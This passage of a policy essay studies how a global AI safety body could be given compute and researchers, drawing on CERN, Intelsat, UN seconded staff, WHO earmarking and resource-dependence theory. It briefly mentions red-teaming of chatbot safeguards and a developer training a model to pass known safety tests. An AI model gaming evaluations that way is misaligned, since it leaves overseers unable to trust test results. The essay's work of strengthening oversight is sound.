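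The scrutiny group is a working example of the certifier that the formulas in the previous section needed. In AI, such a group might decide that a developer claiming 90,000 accelerators needs only 75,000. The scrutiny group has no machines of its own, so it gains nothing directly by setting a low figure. It also can't make anyone provide the amount it decides on, because the pledges are not legally binding. If funders offer too little, the physicists have to store less data or analyse it more slowly.

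Pledging a year ahead could also help a safety body because a government that had already committed next year's chips couldn't easily withdraw them the week after a bad test result. It could still pledge less for the following year.

### Votes that followed use

Intelsat, founded in 1964 to run a global system of communications satellites, gave the most votes to the countries that used it most. Those countries also invested the capital and paid for the service. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how this worked and what it might imply for a shared AI developer.

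The US began with 60.1% of the votes. Its share fell as countries joined, but a limit on new members' votes kept it at or above 50.5%. Estimates of use came from telephone traffic, a seemingly objective measure that depended on which calls the founders chose to count. They included domestic calls of more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

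Intelsat required more than a majority for 14 kinds of important decision. These needed the American votes plus another 12.5% of the total, so at least one European country had to agree. For some of them, including the budget, the additional share fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together had 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay a budget but not block it forever. This gave allies more influence over money than "Intelsat for AGI" would, since that plan doesn't list the budget among its major decisions. In practice, members made most Intelsat decisions unanimously.

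The US got early control of Intelsat in return for promising to renegotiate. Under the permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, its share could not exceed 40% however much it used the satellites. Management also passed from COMSAT, an American company, to Intelsat itself, in a transition that lasted until 1979. Members privatised Intelsat in 2001, after regional satellites and fibre-optic cables had taken much of its business and the Cold War had ended.

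Forethought concludes that governments can build a commercially and strategically important technology together, and that weighted voting and supermajority requirements can give the US primary control while allies keep real influence. It doesn't claim that a joint AGI project is desirable, or that Intelsat is clearly a better model than CERN.

The American share fell only after the most important early decisions. Forethought notes that the US cared most about the choice of satellite and got the type it wanted. If early decisions also matter most in AI, allies who accepted the same bargain might gain their extra votes after the project had trained its most important models.

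Votes based on use would be worse for a safety body. If the invented pool were divided in proportion to the two requests, the developer would use 69% of it and hold 69% of the votes. It could then vote itself more machine time, which would bring it more votes. A cap like Intelsat's would slow this, but a cap at 50% or above wouldn't protect a safety body that was the only other voter.

### Comparing the rules

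The table leaves out COMSAT's day-to-day management and lists CERN's computing grid separately from its budget.

| System | Who pays | What sets the shares | Who decides | Where a dispute goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE | Congress, through the department | Department policy, up to 60% of time | Centre managers, mainly from panel rankings | The same managers, for errors of procedure only |
| ALCC | Congress, through the department | Department policy, 10–30% of time | Department officials, after outside review | Department officials |
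| EuroHPC | The Union and member countries | Contributions to each machine | EuroHPC for the Union's time, hosts for theirs | EU courts |
| CERN budget | Member states, by national income | The Council's budget | The Council, one vote per state | The Council, then the International Court of Justice |
| CERN computing grid | National funders | Yearly pledges | Funders, after independent scrutiny | The funders' board |
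| Intelsat, 1964–73 | Members, by share | Use, with limits that protected the US | The US with some allied votes | A lower threshold after 60 days, for budgets and some other matters |

EuroHPC offers its funders the most secure share of machine time. American scientists must compete for theirs and can lose some of it afterwards. On 1 March 2027, ASCR will take back half the unused hours of any ALCC project that has used less than a quarter of its allocation. A project that had used 2 million of its 10 million node-hours would lose 4 million. A safety tester could easily fall below that threshold, because it may have little to run until a developer finishes a model. Project leaders can ask for an exemption, which an official can grant or refuse.

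INCITE and CERN's grid separate funding from assessment the most. In both, independent experts who do not pay for the machines assess requests, but someone else makes the final decision. ALCC separates these roles less, because the managers whose offices sponsor the research also help select it. At Intelsat, the largest investor also had the most votes, and its own company ran the system.

Most of these systems allocate time on a yearly calendar, which is a poor fit for urgent tests. INCITE's deadline for 2027 was 15 June 2026, and access begins on 1 February 2027. If the next round keeps the same dates, a team that discovered an urgent need in July 2026 would wait about 19 months. The directors' reserve takes requests all year, but its largest awards are only thousands of node-hours, far less than a typical INCITE award.

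ALCC exists partly to provide computing time in national emergencies. The DOE Office of Science (2009) cites the time that the Army Corps of Engineers received for storm-surge calculations after Hurricane Katrina. In 2009, ALCC accepted proposals all year. Its latest call had a single January deadline for time starting in July, and an AI safety body would need access faster than that.

CERN has the clearest penalty for late payment. A member loses its vote if it owes more than its contributions for the current year and the previous one combined, unless two thirds of all members agree that the cause was beyond its control. A laboratory with many contributors can tolerate that delay. The rule would work less well for a safety body with two main funders, because either government could stop paying after an unwelcome test and keep its vote for up to two years, while the body lost half its income.

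Matching funds, which EuroHPC uses for some gigafactory money, could make a shortfall worse. If one partner withdraws $10 million, the other may have to withdraw the same amount. EuroHPC reduces this risk by requiring countries to commit before it selects a site. American users pay nothing for open research, so they can't fall behind on payments, but they all depend on one payer whose priorities may change. The department already plans a leading role for its computing programme in the Genesis Mission, according to the DOE Office of Science's *FY 2027 Request Narrative ASCR*.

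### Where the analogy fails

Researchers who share a supercomputer mostly don't inspect one another. An astrophysicist on Frontier can't stop a fusion team from using its own results, so the fusion team has no special reason to want the astrophysicist to have fewer hours. An AI developer could want a safety body to have fewer hours whenever that body was about to test its model. The safety body could also claim more hours than it needed, to try to slow the developer.

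Being refused machine time also does less harm to scientists than it would to national AI developers. INCITE turned away about 50 worthwhile projects for 2026, but most of those scientists can apply again or use a smaller machine. A national developer that lost a year's training time might fall behind a foreign rival, and its government would probably not accept a peer-review panel's ranking as final. Forethought makes a related point in comparing AGI with Intelsat. It argues that the military uses of AGI would matter more than those of satellites, so governments may be less willing to share it.

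Peer review would also be harder to run. INCITE's reviewers can read every proposal in their field, and typically 10–15% of those reviewers work outside the US. A developer would have to show its training plans to reviewers who might work for its competitors.

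## How can scarce researchers be divided?

Scientific facilities divide machine hours but mostly leave hiring to the universities and laboratories that employ their users. A global safety body and a national developer would also compete for researchers. Under dominant resource fairness, the safety body received 667 of the 1,000 researchers in the invented example, but those who would rather build models could refuse to join it.

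Researchers' knowledge also depends on where they work. Someone who works on a developer's next model every day probably knows more about its faults than a tester who first sees it two weeks before release, but that knowledge soon goes out of date once the person leaves the developer. An operator can wipe a chip before the next user gets it, but a researcher who changes jobs still remembers the old employer's methods. Ho and colleagues worry that people with access to advanced models could copy the weights or work out how to build something similar. They suggest limiting who may join a safety project and restricting what its staff can see.

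Nationality and security clearance (a government's permission to see its secrets) narrow the choice further. Suppose the national developer may hire only its own citizens with clearance, and 400 of the 1,000 researchers qualify. An allocator who gave each side 500 people would assign the developer at least 100 it couldn't employ. The safety body could hire from all 1,000, but the developer might not give the other 600 access to its models.

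### The drain from the laboratories

The central dilemma, which Ho and colleagues raised in 2023, is that a separate safety project may draw safety researchers away from AI developers. Those researchers may understand new systems less well from outside, and the developers would then have fewer people in-house who can spot a problem.

The size of this loss depends on where the recruits come from. Ho and colleagues hoped that a project's reputation, compute and engineers would also attract people who don't yet work on safety. If the safety body hires 200 researchers, 150 from developers' safety teams and the rest from other fields, the number of people working on safety rises by only 50. It rises by 150 if only 50 of the recruits come from those teams.

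The argument for letting some researchers leave AI developers is that independent researchers can speak more freely, whereas an employee who publicly calls the company's new model dangerous may lose their job. The Associated Press reports that President Trump made a series of changes to AI policy after a little-known Anthropic engineer resigned and warned about the dangers of AI development. This doesn't prove that the warning caused the changes. People presumably listened partly because the engineer had worked at Anthropic.

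Researchers who move to a government institute may not be able to speak freely either. According to the Associated Press, officials at CAISI, the American testing centre, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, and the centre has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials described the arrangement anonymously to protect current staff. A global body should be less exposed to pressure from any one government, unless that government also supplies many of its staff.

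Developers could instead make it safer for employees to speak. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes a dissent channel for technical staff in a project run by the US government. The channel would have to resolve complaints as well as receive them, and a representative would speak for complainants to keep them anonymous. She also suggests legal protection for people who disclose information because they reasonably believe it would make a catastrophe less likely. Even with a representative, managers of a team of six may guess who complained.

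Hastings-Woodhouse expects the teams working directly with models to learn of new risks first, so researchers probably most need to be close to the developer while a model is in training. They most need independence when judging whether a finished model is safe to release, because the developer then has the most to lose from a finding that it is unsafe. Some research needs less of either. Ho and colleagues note that researchers can develop tests through a model's online interface, and that studying a model's inner workings requires its weights, though an older model may be enough.

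The number of researchers who move to the safety body also matters. If 5 of a laboratory's 50 safety researchers move, the laboratory loses a tenth of its safety staff and the safety body gains people who know how frontier models are made. If 45 move, the laboratory may have too few left to catch new problems, and the safety body may learn about them only after the laboratory has missed them.

### Recruiting, training and keeping people

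Moving people is much easier inside one company. Anthropic transferred about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in 2026, roughly five times CAISSI's estimated staff. Those engineers kept the same employer, so the company didn't have to outbid anyone or share its secrets with another organisation. Their new work also overlaps only partly with safety research. The transfer is therefore weak evidence that an outside allocator could do the same.

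A safety body could offer higher pay. Marsh notes that US federal salaries, even under special hiring rules, are low by the standards of AI companies and even nonprofits. Raising pay is expensive because existing staff will want the same raise. Suppose a body employs 100 researchers at $200,000 each and has to offer $300,000 to attract 10 more. The recruits' salaries cost $3 million a year and the raises cost $10 million, so each recruit effectively costs $1.3 million a year. The $13 million total is more than CAISSI's annual appropriation.

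Better pay could also draw even more safety researchers away from developers, since many of the best-qualified applicants already do safety work there. And it wouldn't fix an unstable workplace. The Associated Press reports that CAISSI's director was hired and fired within days in April 2026 and that the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute is now also its acting director. Marsh adds that heavy management can put off applicants who are used to working independently.

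Training new researchers would enlarge the pool, but it takes years and uses the time of experienced people, who are in short supply. Developers can also hire the graduates. If a safety body trained 100 people and 70 joined developers, it might still consider the money well spent, provided some of the 70 worked on safety. It could require graduates to stay for two years, but that might discourage the best applicants, who have other offers.

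Developers could slow departures from the safety body by promising not to recruit its staff for a year after they leave. But such agreements hold down researchers' pay, can break competition law and may make people reluctant to join the safety body. A narrower rule seems better. It would bar testers from joining a developer whose model they had tested in the past year, and the safety body would pay them if this left them without work. The rule would also reduce the temptation to be lenient with a future employer.

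### Sharing people between employers

Ho and colleagues suggested joint appointments and advisory roles. Joint appointments would keep safety researchers close to frontier models, but the safety body and the company would both want them most in the weeks before a release. They also shouldn't judge their own company's model, so the safety body would lose their help on the model they know best.

Marsh proposes a reserve corps, which the US government could set up under the Defense Production Act. This law gives the government powers over industry for national defence. Members would keep their normal jobs until the government called them up. But in an AI emergency, developers would need the same people to deal with their own systems. A global body would also have to rely on governments to call up the members.

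*Embedded evaluators* work inside a developer but for an outside organisation. This may be the best answer to the dilemma for tests before release, because the evaluators can watch a model develop without being paid by its maker. They still depend on the maker for access. The Associated Press reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted independent evaluation firms, but that the companies can limit those firms' access and go without their evaluations. A treaty or national law could give evaluators a right to enter. Even then, people who spend a year in the same office may become reluctant to embarrass their colleagues, so the safety body might rotate them, although some of their knowledge of the developer would be lost.

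### The UN's borrowed staff

Researchers could also be seconded to the safety body, working there full time and later returning to their old employers. The United Nations relied heavily on secondment in the 1990s, when it too had urgent work and too little money to hire. It mostly borrowed soldiers, lawyers and technical experts, so the comparison with AI researchers is an analogy.

Governments lent experts to the UN, which called them *gratis personnel*, and went on paying their salaries. A UN spokesman told the journal of the G-77, a coalition of developing countries, that this lending expanded when peacekeeping suddenly grew and the UN had too few staff to handle 80,000 troops in 18 places. In October 1996 the peacekeeping department had 141 lent military officers, 17 of them in the field, according to the United Nations (1997). Other lent staff helped to dispose of Iraq's weapons or worked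 for the war crimes tribunals for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia. About 80% of all lent staff came from developed countries.

Governments paid about $12.5 million a year in salaries for the 124 officers at the department, but the UN still paid for their offices, equipment, travel and other support, which cost about a third as much. Support could cost an AI safety body far more, because renting the 20 accelerators that each safety researcher needed in the earlier example would cost roughly $260,000 to $530,000 a year.

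UN member states debated the use of lent staff in March 1997 (United Nations, 1997). Tanzania's representative, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said that only countries able to pay for staff in New York could lend them. Of the 34 countries that had lent people to the peacekeeping department, 13 were among the group's 132 members. Only one of 63 people lent to the tribunals came from a group member. He also complained that some of the countries pushing hardest to cut the UN's resources supported the use of lent staff.

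Other objections were about loyalty. Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids staff to take instructions from governments, but it didn't apply to lent staff, who were not accountable to the Secretary-General. Cuba's representative accused some governments of using lent staff to influence decisions and collect sensitive information. Pakistan's representative said that 125 of the peacekeeping department's 143 military officers were on loan, and that in some cases the UN had in effect subcontracted a department's work to a few countries.

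The US replied that normal recruitment would not have filled the posts in time and that paying for them might break the UN's budget ceiling. The European Union said that the tribunals' prosecutors could not have achieved their results without borrowed lawyers and investigators. Both sides had a point, because the UN needed the people, but lending them let rich governments choose which parts of the UN's work to staff.

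The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 51/243, *Gratis personnel provided by Governments and other entities*, without a vote on 15 September 1997. It ruled out financial reasons as grounds for seeking staff on loan and told the Secretary-General to quickly phase out most of those the UN already had. It allowed exceptions for very specialised skills that the UN lacked and for temporary, urgent help with new or expanded tasks. Interns and some technical experts fell outside the ban.

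By November, 204 of the lent staff covered by the phase-out remained, 130 of them in peacekeeping, according to the United Nations' *Phasing out the use of gratis personnel in the Secretariat* (1997). The Secretary-General warned that a sudden large withdrawal would seriously endanger the peacekeeping department's work, and planned to complete the phase-out by the end of 1999. In April 1998 the head of peacekeeping promised to try to finish that year and to open 106 replacement posts to all countries, the United Nations (1998) reported. The final deadline was 28 February 1999.

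Governments then had to pay for the replacements through the UN's budget. The Assembly's budget committee approved converting the 106 posts within a total of 400 temporary ones (United Nations, 1998). The United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves Text on Gratis Personnel* (1998) describes a finding that the two tribunals had broken the new rule by borrowing people because normal recruitment took too long. A safety body with the same hiring delays would probably be tempted to borrow people too.

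There is little evidence about what the department lost. *New Peacekeeping Deployments Not Prevented by Threats, Killings* (United Nations, 1998) records that in October 1998 the European Union feared a "dangerous setback" if military and police expertise fell substantially. It also records that Jordan, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, still thought the movement's countries had too few of the department's posts. A few weeks after the deadline, Nepal's representative said the department's overall efficiency had not noticeably suffered (United Nations, 1999), but this was one government's impression, given too soon to settle much.

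### Who controls a seconded researcher?

The employer who decides a researcher's next job may have more influence over them than the one who assigns their current work. This table compares the main arrangements. The entries on promotion and return describe the usual pattern, but contracts can differ.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who assigns the work | Who promotes | Where the person returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
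| Permanent hire | Safety body | Safety body | Safety body | Nowhere in particular |
| Officer lent to the UN | Home government | UN | Home government | Home armed forces |
| Secondment paid by the safety body | Safety body | Safety body | Home employer | Home employer |
| Joint appointment | Both | Both | Both | Stays with both |
| Embedded evaluator | Outside organisation | Outside organisation, within the access allowed | Outside organisation | Outside organisation |

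Suppose a national developer lends a researcher to the safety body for two years, and after 20 months she finds a serious fault in the developer's new model. She may feel pressure to play it down even if nobody threatens her, because she knows that in four months her old manager will decide what she works on and whether she gets promoted.

If the safety body pays a researcher's salary, the developer can't stop the payments, but it still controls her career. The UN's reform had the same limit. According to the United Nations, about 36 of the 106 replacement posts still needed officers in active military or police service. Those officers presumably expected to return to their own forces.

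AI researchers may be harder to control than army officers because many could find another job quickly, though this is less true of those whose skills and clearance mainly suit one national project. Marsh recommends secondments in which the sending organisation pays most of the salary, because federal pay is low. This arrangement seems reasonable when a university lends someone to advise on policy, but much riskier when a developer lends someone to test AI models.

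### What a secondment contract would need to say

The General Assembly's 1997 rules are a useful start. They gave lent staff the same duties as regular staff and applied Article 100's ban on outside instructions to them. They also required open selection, with all member states told when the UN needed people. A contract for AI researchers would need to go further:

- The safety body chooses the researcher from an open list of applicants. The UN had mostly accepted the people governments nominated without checking their backgrounds itself.
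- The safety body pays the salary. If it can't match the researcher's usual pay, a fund with several contributors makes up the difference. Rich countries could also use the fund to pay for researchers from poorer ones. The UN had a fund of this kind for military officers, but by October 1996 it had supported only four people.
- The researcher takes instructions only from the safety body and has no part in judging the home employer's models.
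- The posting lasts for a fixed period, perhaps two years, and the home employer can't end it early. The researcher can still resign.
- Both employers agree in writing which secrets the researcher may use or pass on. Evidence of serious danger is exempt, and the researcher may report it without the home employer's permission.
- The safety body writes the performance reviews, and the home employer has to use them when it decides on promotion.
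- The home employer guarantees a job at the same level or higher, with the pay rises the researcher would have received by staying.

The job guarantee is the hardest part to enforce. A developer could give a returning researcher the same title and salary but nothing interesting to do, and a court would struggle to decide whether that broke the contract. The contract could at least make it easier to go elsewhere by promising a payment, perhaps a year's salary if the researcher leaves within six months of returning.

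## How could allocating resources give control beyond a formal role?

A safety body can come under the same pressure as a seconded researcher if someone else decides each year how many chips it gets. Formally, the safety body chooses which models to test, what to publish and when, while the allocator only hands out computing time. But this role might also give the allocator some control over those choices.

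The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The recipient needs the resource.
2. It can't readily get the resource elsewhere.
3. The allocator can vary the supply at will.
4. The recipient can tell what the allocator wants.
5. So the recipient adjusts decisions that are formally its own.

Nobody seems to have tested this on an AI safety body. The theory comes from sociology and economics, so applying it here is reasoning by analogy.

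### Need and alternatives

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to calling a person or group powerful without specifying over whom. He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could potentially overcome, and proposed a simple equation:

power of A over B = dependence of B on A.

B depends more on A when B cares more about goals that A can help or hinder, and less when those goals are easier to reach without A, allowing for the drawbacks of the alternatives. Emerson reported experiments in which people conformed more to a group when they had more invested in it, and less when other groups accepted them. Small groups are very different from international organisations, though he meant the theory to cover both.

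In Emerson's account, depending on someone for one thing can give them power over you in other matters. His example is a person drawn into crime by someone whose love and respect they need. Similarly, a safety body that needs chips might give way to its supplier over a publication.

The first premise fails for some safety work. A body that only tried to get past chatbots' safeguards, as the British red team did with ChatGPT, could probably carry on after losing most of its chips, but a body that trains comparison models couldn't. The latter could escape its dependence by giving up that research, and Emerson lists such withdrawal among the ways a weaker side can restore the balance. But the allocator would then have changed the research programme without asking for the change.

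Whether the second premise holds depends on the resource. Given money and enough notice, a safety body can rent chips from other suppliers, but it can get an unreleased model from only one supplier. A government might close the market for chips, though. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the US Defense Production Act may let the president control the distribution of computing resources, which could effectively ban frontier training outside a government project. People dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

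### Discretion

In *The External Control of Organizations*, Pfeffer and Salancik (1978) built on Emerson's idea to explain how organisations deal with those that supply them, an approach that became known as *resource dependence*. They argued that dependence makes outside control "both possible and almost inevitable" (quoted on the Stanford Graduate School of Business page about the book).

"Almost inevitable" seems too strong for a supplier with no discretion. Jaquette's lecture notes, *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power*, list discretion as a separate condition in Pfeffer and Salancik's account and give the example of an electric company. Every organisation needs electricity, but the company can't simply refuse to sell it, so the company has little say over what its customers do.

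An entitlement to chips could work the same way if somebody enforced it quickly. Its wording would also matter, because an allocator who had to supply 219 million accelerator-hours a year (25,000 accelerators running all year) might still deliver most of them after the developer had released its model.

*More than a Metaphor* (Wry, Cobb and Aldrich, 2013) examined every study in 29 leading journals that cited Pfeffer and Salancik's book on resource dependence between 1978 and 2011. Most cited it only in passing, but where researchers used it to predict mergers, joint ventures, shared directors or changes of chief executive, the results largely supported the predictions. These results are good evidence that organisations try to manage their dependence, but weaker, indirect evidence that a tester would change its findings to please a supplier.

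If any of the first three premises fails completely, the allocator can't gain leverage by threatening to withhold resources. More often the premises fail only partly, so it helps to estimate how much withholding them would hurt the recipient.

### What a refusal would cost

Suppose the safety body in the invented example receives 25,000 accelerators, and its output grows with the square root of its compute, so that four times the chips produce twice the results. If the allocator refuses everything it is free to refuse, the body keeps its guaranteed accelerators and rents what it can. The share of output it loses is

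1 − √((guaranteed + rentable) / 25,000).

| Guaranteed | Rentable elsewhere | Left after a refusal | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 55% |
| 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 | 11% |
| 20,000 | 5,000 | 25,000 | 0% |

With both the guarantee and the rental, a refusal doesn't reduce the body's output, but it does cost money. The outside option protects the body only if the body can afford it. At the rental prices used earlier, 5,000 accelerators for a year would cost roughly $66 million to $131 million, which could be more than the British institute's whole budget.

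The square root is an assumption, and it fits some projects badly. The comparison model described earlier needs 15,000 accelerators for six months. If the body had only 5,000, it would miss the deadline and lose the whole project, but a guaranteed 20,000 would let it finish on time whatever the allocator did.

The table also leaves out what the allocator gains by refusing. If the allocator is the developer, keeping the 25,000 accelerators gives it 100,000 instead of 75,000, which raises its output by about 15% under the same formula. It might therefore refuse simply because it needs the chips, and the safety body would have trouble telling whether the refusal was a punishment.

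### Influence without a threat

A developer that allocates the safety body's chips may get a gentler report without asking for one. Suppose the body's director sees a one-in-five chance that a harsh report would lead the developer to refuse it chips, leaving only the 5,000 accelerators it can rent. A refusal would cut the body's output by 55%, so the expected loss is a fifth of that, or 11% of output. That might be enough for the director to move a finding from the summary to an appendix, and the developer might never learn that anyone had considered putting it in the summary.

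Emerson treated power as a potential that may not show in every interaction between two parties. He imagined two children who have only each other to play with. A third child moves into the neighbourhood and befriends one of them, who now needs the old playmate less. Emerson predicted that the child with the new friend would gradually come to dominate the old playmate, possibly without any of the children understanding why.

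He also described *cost reduction*, in which people change their values so that giving in is less painful. Safety researchers who keep losing compute for deception tests may come to believe that the tests were never very informative. Replacing the allocator at that point wouldn't bring the tests back, at least not quickly.

The fourth premise fails if the recipient can't work out what the allocator wants, because the recipient then can't adjust its work to suit. The allocator can still affect which work gets done by choosing between projects. If researchers propose ten projects and the allocator gives time to the six least likely to embarrass it, the other four don't happen, even though nobody has altered a plan or a finding.

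The conclusion doesn't strictly follow even if all four premises are true. The recipient must also prefer giving way to losing the supply, and must expect the allocator to notice whether it gives way. The argument fails for a director who would rather resign than change a finding. *Resource Dependence Theory Part II, Managing*, another set of lecture notes, lists compliance as only one response to a powerful supplier, alongside avoiding fulfilling its demands and avoiding dependence on it.

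### Channels of influence

An allocator can do much more than grant or refuse a request. The cases in this table are invented. They assume the developer is the allocator, but most would apply to any allocator that cared about the results.

| Channel | What the allocator does | What the safety body might change |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Grants 10,000 accelerators instead of 25,000 | It drops the comparison model and tests only finished models |
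| Timing | Delivers the full 25,000 a month after the release | Its tests can no longer delay the release |
| Queue priority | Interrupts safety jobs whenever a training run is waiting | It gives up week-long tests of AI agents |
| Quality of chips | Supplies older chips with too little memory for the newest model | It studies last year's model |
| Conditions | Requires 60 days' notice of any publication | It writes each report with the developer's lawyers in mind |
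| Earmarks | Allows only tests for help with biological weapons | It postpones its work on deception |
| Renewal | Decides next year's share two weeks after a major report is due | It delays the report or softens it |
| Research plans | Reads in an application which weaknesses the body will look for | It may find nothing, because the developer has trained the model to pass those tests |

An outsider could easily notice the cut in the amount of compute. Queue priority is much harder to check, because it may depend on thousands of small scheduling decisions, each with a plausible technical reason.

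### Control through knowledge

Someone can also gain control by knowing more than the person with the right to decide. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modelled a superior who may choose any project and a subordinate who investigates the options and recommends one. Some options are bad enough that a superior who knows nothing about them won't risk choosing by herself. As long as their aims are fairly similar, she approves whatever he recommends, so he has real authority even though she keeps formal authority.

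If the superior becomes informed with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, the subordinate has real authority when only the subordinate is informed, which has probability (1 − *E*)*e*. Suppose a board of states divides the pool on its staff's advice, and the board understands 30% of the scheduling decisions while the staff understand 80%. The staff then effectively make 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%, of the decisions. If tight deadlines mean the board understands only 10%, the staff's share rises to 72%.

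Aghion and Tirole argue that subordinates gain real authority from factors that include overloaded superiors, urgent decisions and having several superiors. All three would probably apply under a board of busy diplomats, so the engineer who manages the compute queue may gain real authority over who gets compute.

The allocator learns things from applications for machine time that it would not otherwise know. In the model, a subordinate whose aims differ sharply from the superior's does better by withholding information, because a better-informed superior would interfere more. A safety body might likewise keep its research plans vague. But reviewers would then have a fair reason to score its applications poorly, so it could get less machine time.

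### The safety body as allocator

If the safety body hands out the chips, it gains this kind of control only if the premises hold for the developer. The developer needs chips, and it knows what the safety body wants because the body publishes its concerns. Its alternatives depend on the law. If the safety body withheld all 75,000 of the developer's accelerators and the developer could rent 30,000 elsewhere, it would lose about 37% of its output by the same square-root formula. If a treaty put every large cluster into the common pool, the developer would have nowhere else to rent and would lose all of its output.

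Refusing part of a request for compute could be enough to change what a developer builds. If a training run needs 60,000 accelerators for four months, it would take about six months with 40,000. The safety body might offer the smaller number and mention that it worries about models that keep learning after release. The developer could then drop that feature to get the other 20,000 accelerators, even though no rule banned the feature.

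These numbers probably overstate the safety body's control. Aghion and Tirole point out that owning an asset can give the owner authority over its use, but the machines would be located in some country, perhaps the developer's own. That country's government could take over the building or stop paying the safety body. The developer's engineers would also know more about the training run than the safety body would. If they claimed that a pause would waste two months of work, the safety body might have to believe them.

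### A third state that funds both

Suppose a third state pays for 40% of each side's chips, or 10,000 for the safety body and 30,000 for the developer. The state has no formal say over tests or models. If it withdrew, each side would lose about 23% of its output, but the state would also lose whatever it hoped to gain from supporting them.

A threat to move chips from one recipient to the other is more believable. If the state transfers 5,000 accelerators from the safety body to the developer, the safety body loses 11% of its output and the developer gains 3%, while the state pays the same. The state might use this threat to have a rival country's models tested first, or to get its own companies early access to the developer's model.

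Other governments would want different things. Wry and colleagues think later researchers neglected the most distinctive part of Pfeffer and Salancik's work, on conflicting demands like these. An organisation can't satisfy all of them, and satisfying one limits what it can do for the others. A safety body with several funders could refuse the third state's request because another funder would object. Refusing would be safer if no single funder supplied much.

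The two recipients might also refuse together. Emerson lists such coalitions as one way to balance power and compares them to workers forming a union. This coalition looks fragile because the state could offer either recipient the other's chips.

### Does the allocator depend on the recipient too?

A developer may need the safety body as much as the safety body needs its chips, for instance if customers or regulators won't accept a model without the body's approval. Emerson argues that when power is equal, each side can still influence the other. The two could settle on a steady supply of chips in return for lenient reports, which would suit them both but leave the public less protected than if they had quarrelled.

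A better reason for optimism is that exploiting a partner can backfire. Piskorski and Casciaro argue that when two parties depend heavily on each other, an imbalance of power leads to disputes about fairness and fewer exchanges. The stronger party gets a larger share of a much smaller gain and can end up worse off than it would with equal power. Profit rates in American industries from 1977 to 1992 supported this prediction. But those companies wanted to trade, whereas a developer might welcome fewer safety tests.

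Heavy mutual dependence could also lead the two organisations to merge. In a separate study of mergers between American public companies in different industries from 1985 to 2000, Casciaro and Piskorski found that mutual dependence encouraged mergers, while an imbalance of power discouraged them. A merger may make sense for a manufacturer and its supplier, but it would end a safety body's independence.

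### Would punishment be too embarrassing?

Cutting the safety body's resources after a bad report would attract attention, which probably deters the crudest kind of retaliation. This deterrent is weaker when chips are scarce. Requests exceed the pool by 30,000 accelerators, so somebody has to go short every year, and the allocator can always say that it was the safety body's turn. Attention also doesn't help if the director softens a report in advance, because then there is no punishment for anyone to see.

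### When leverage is accountability

Some people would say that public organisations should be subject to this influence. Governments pay for the chips, and a safety body that wastes them or publishes careless research should expect fewer the next year. If nobody could refuse its requests for resources, the body might become complacent or pursue questions that interest only its own staff.

Emerson treats authority as power that a group has approved for certain purposes. A dean can make a professor hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty supports that demand. If the dean used the same sanctions to get his car polished, the faculty would side with the professor. Similarly, member states could approve of an allocator cutting the safety body's hours because half of them went unused, but presumably not of a cut meant to hide a test result.

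A single cut can serve both purposes, and the allocator may sincerely believe it is acting for the respectable one. With a formal decision, somebody is responsible. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts for a US government project, with legal authority from Congress to approve or block the training of new models. A developer that changed its plans to satisfy this board would be answering to people whose job was to judge those plans. If it made the same change to move up the queue for resources, nobody would have to explain the decision or defend it to the member states.

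## Have funders and suppliers gained such control in practice?

Funders have taken large sums away from international organisations, shaped how those organisations spend what remains, and helped force out the head of one. There is much less evidence that they have changed what inspectors or testers concluded. The AI cases are recent and mostly concern what safety staff could study, see or publish. The older cases come from health and weapons inspection, so they apply to a global AI safety body only by analogy.

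### Earmarked money at the World Health Organization

The World Health Organization (WHO) is probably the best-known organisation whose donors choose much of its work. Member states' assessed contributions covered only about 16% of its budget for 2020–21. Most of the rest came from voluntary contributions, and donors earmarked almost 90% of those. Member states voted on the budget as a whole, but individual donors decided what roughly three quarters of it could pay for.

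Devi Sridhar and Ngaire Woods called this "Trojan multilateralism" in a 2013 article of that name. The money passes through an international organisation, so it looks like collective action, but each donor keeps much of the control it would have if it spent the money itself. A donor that can stop paying for one programme can supervise its staff more closely than a government with one vote among more than 190 can. This explains how donors could gain control but doesn't measure how far the WHO's priorities moved.

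In a 2008 *Lancet* paper, David Stuckler and colleagues tried to measure that by comparing the WHO's spending with the causes of illness and death. In 2006–07, 87% of the budget went to infectious diseases, 12% to non-communicable ones such as heart disease and cancer, and less than 1% to injuries and violence. Infectious diseases received a larger share of voluntary contributions than of assessed ones.

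The difference between how earmarked and unearmarked money is spent can exaggerate how much donors changed. Suppose WHO staff want to spend $60 of every $100 on infectious disease, and donors earmark $50 for it. The staff can put $10 of the other $50 into infectious disease and $40 into everything else. The two halves of the budget are then spent very differently, but the total for infectious disease is what the staff wanted. If donors earmark $75, though, spending on infectious disease will be above $60 however the staff spend the other $25. The WHO was much closer to the second situation, so donors probably did shift its priorities. Some of them may have had good reasons, since vaccines save many lives per dollar.

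Threats to cut the WHO's funding have been less effective. In 2003 the American sugar industry threatened to lobby Congress to end US funding, which it put at $406 million, unless the WHO withdrew an expert report advising people to get less than 10% of their energy from added sugars. The WHO published the report anyway. But the diet strategy that member states adopted the following year left out the 10% figure, after the US government had criticised the science.

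In May 2020 President Trump gave the WHO 30 days to commit to major improvements or lose American funding permanently. He did not get the changes he wanted, and 11 days later he announced that the US was leaving. President Biden cancelled the departure in January 2021.

In May 2022, the WHO's members tried to reduce its dependence on donors by agreeing to raise assessed contributions in stages to half of the 2022–23 core budget, by 2030–31 at the latest. The target is fixed at about $2.5 billion per two-year budget, so it will be less than half if the budget grows. Members approved 20% increases in 2023 and 2025.

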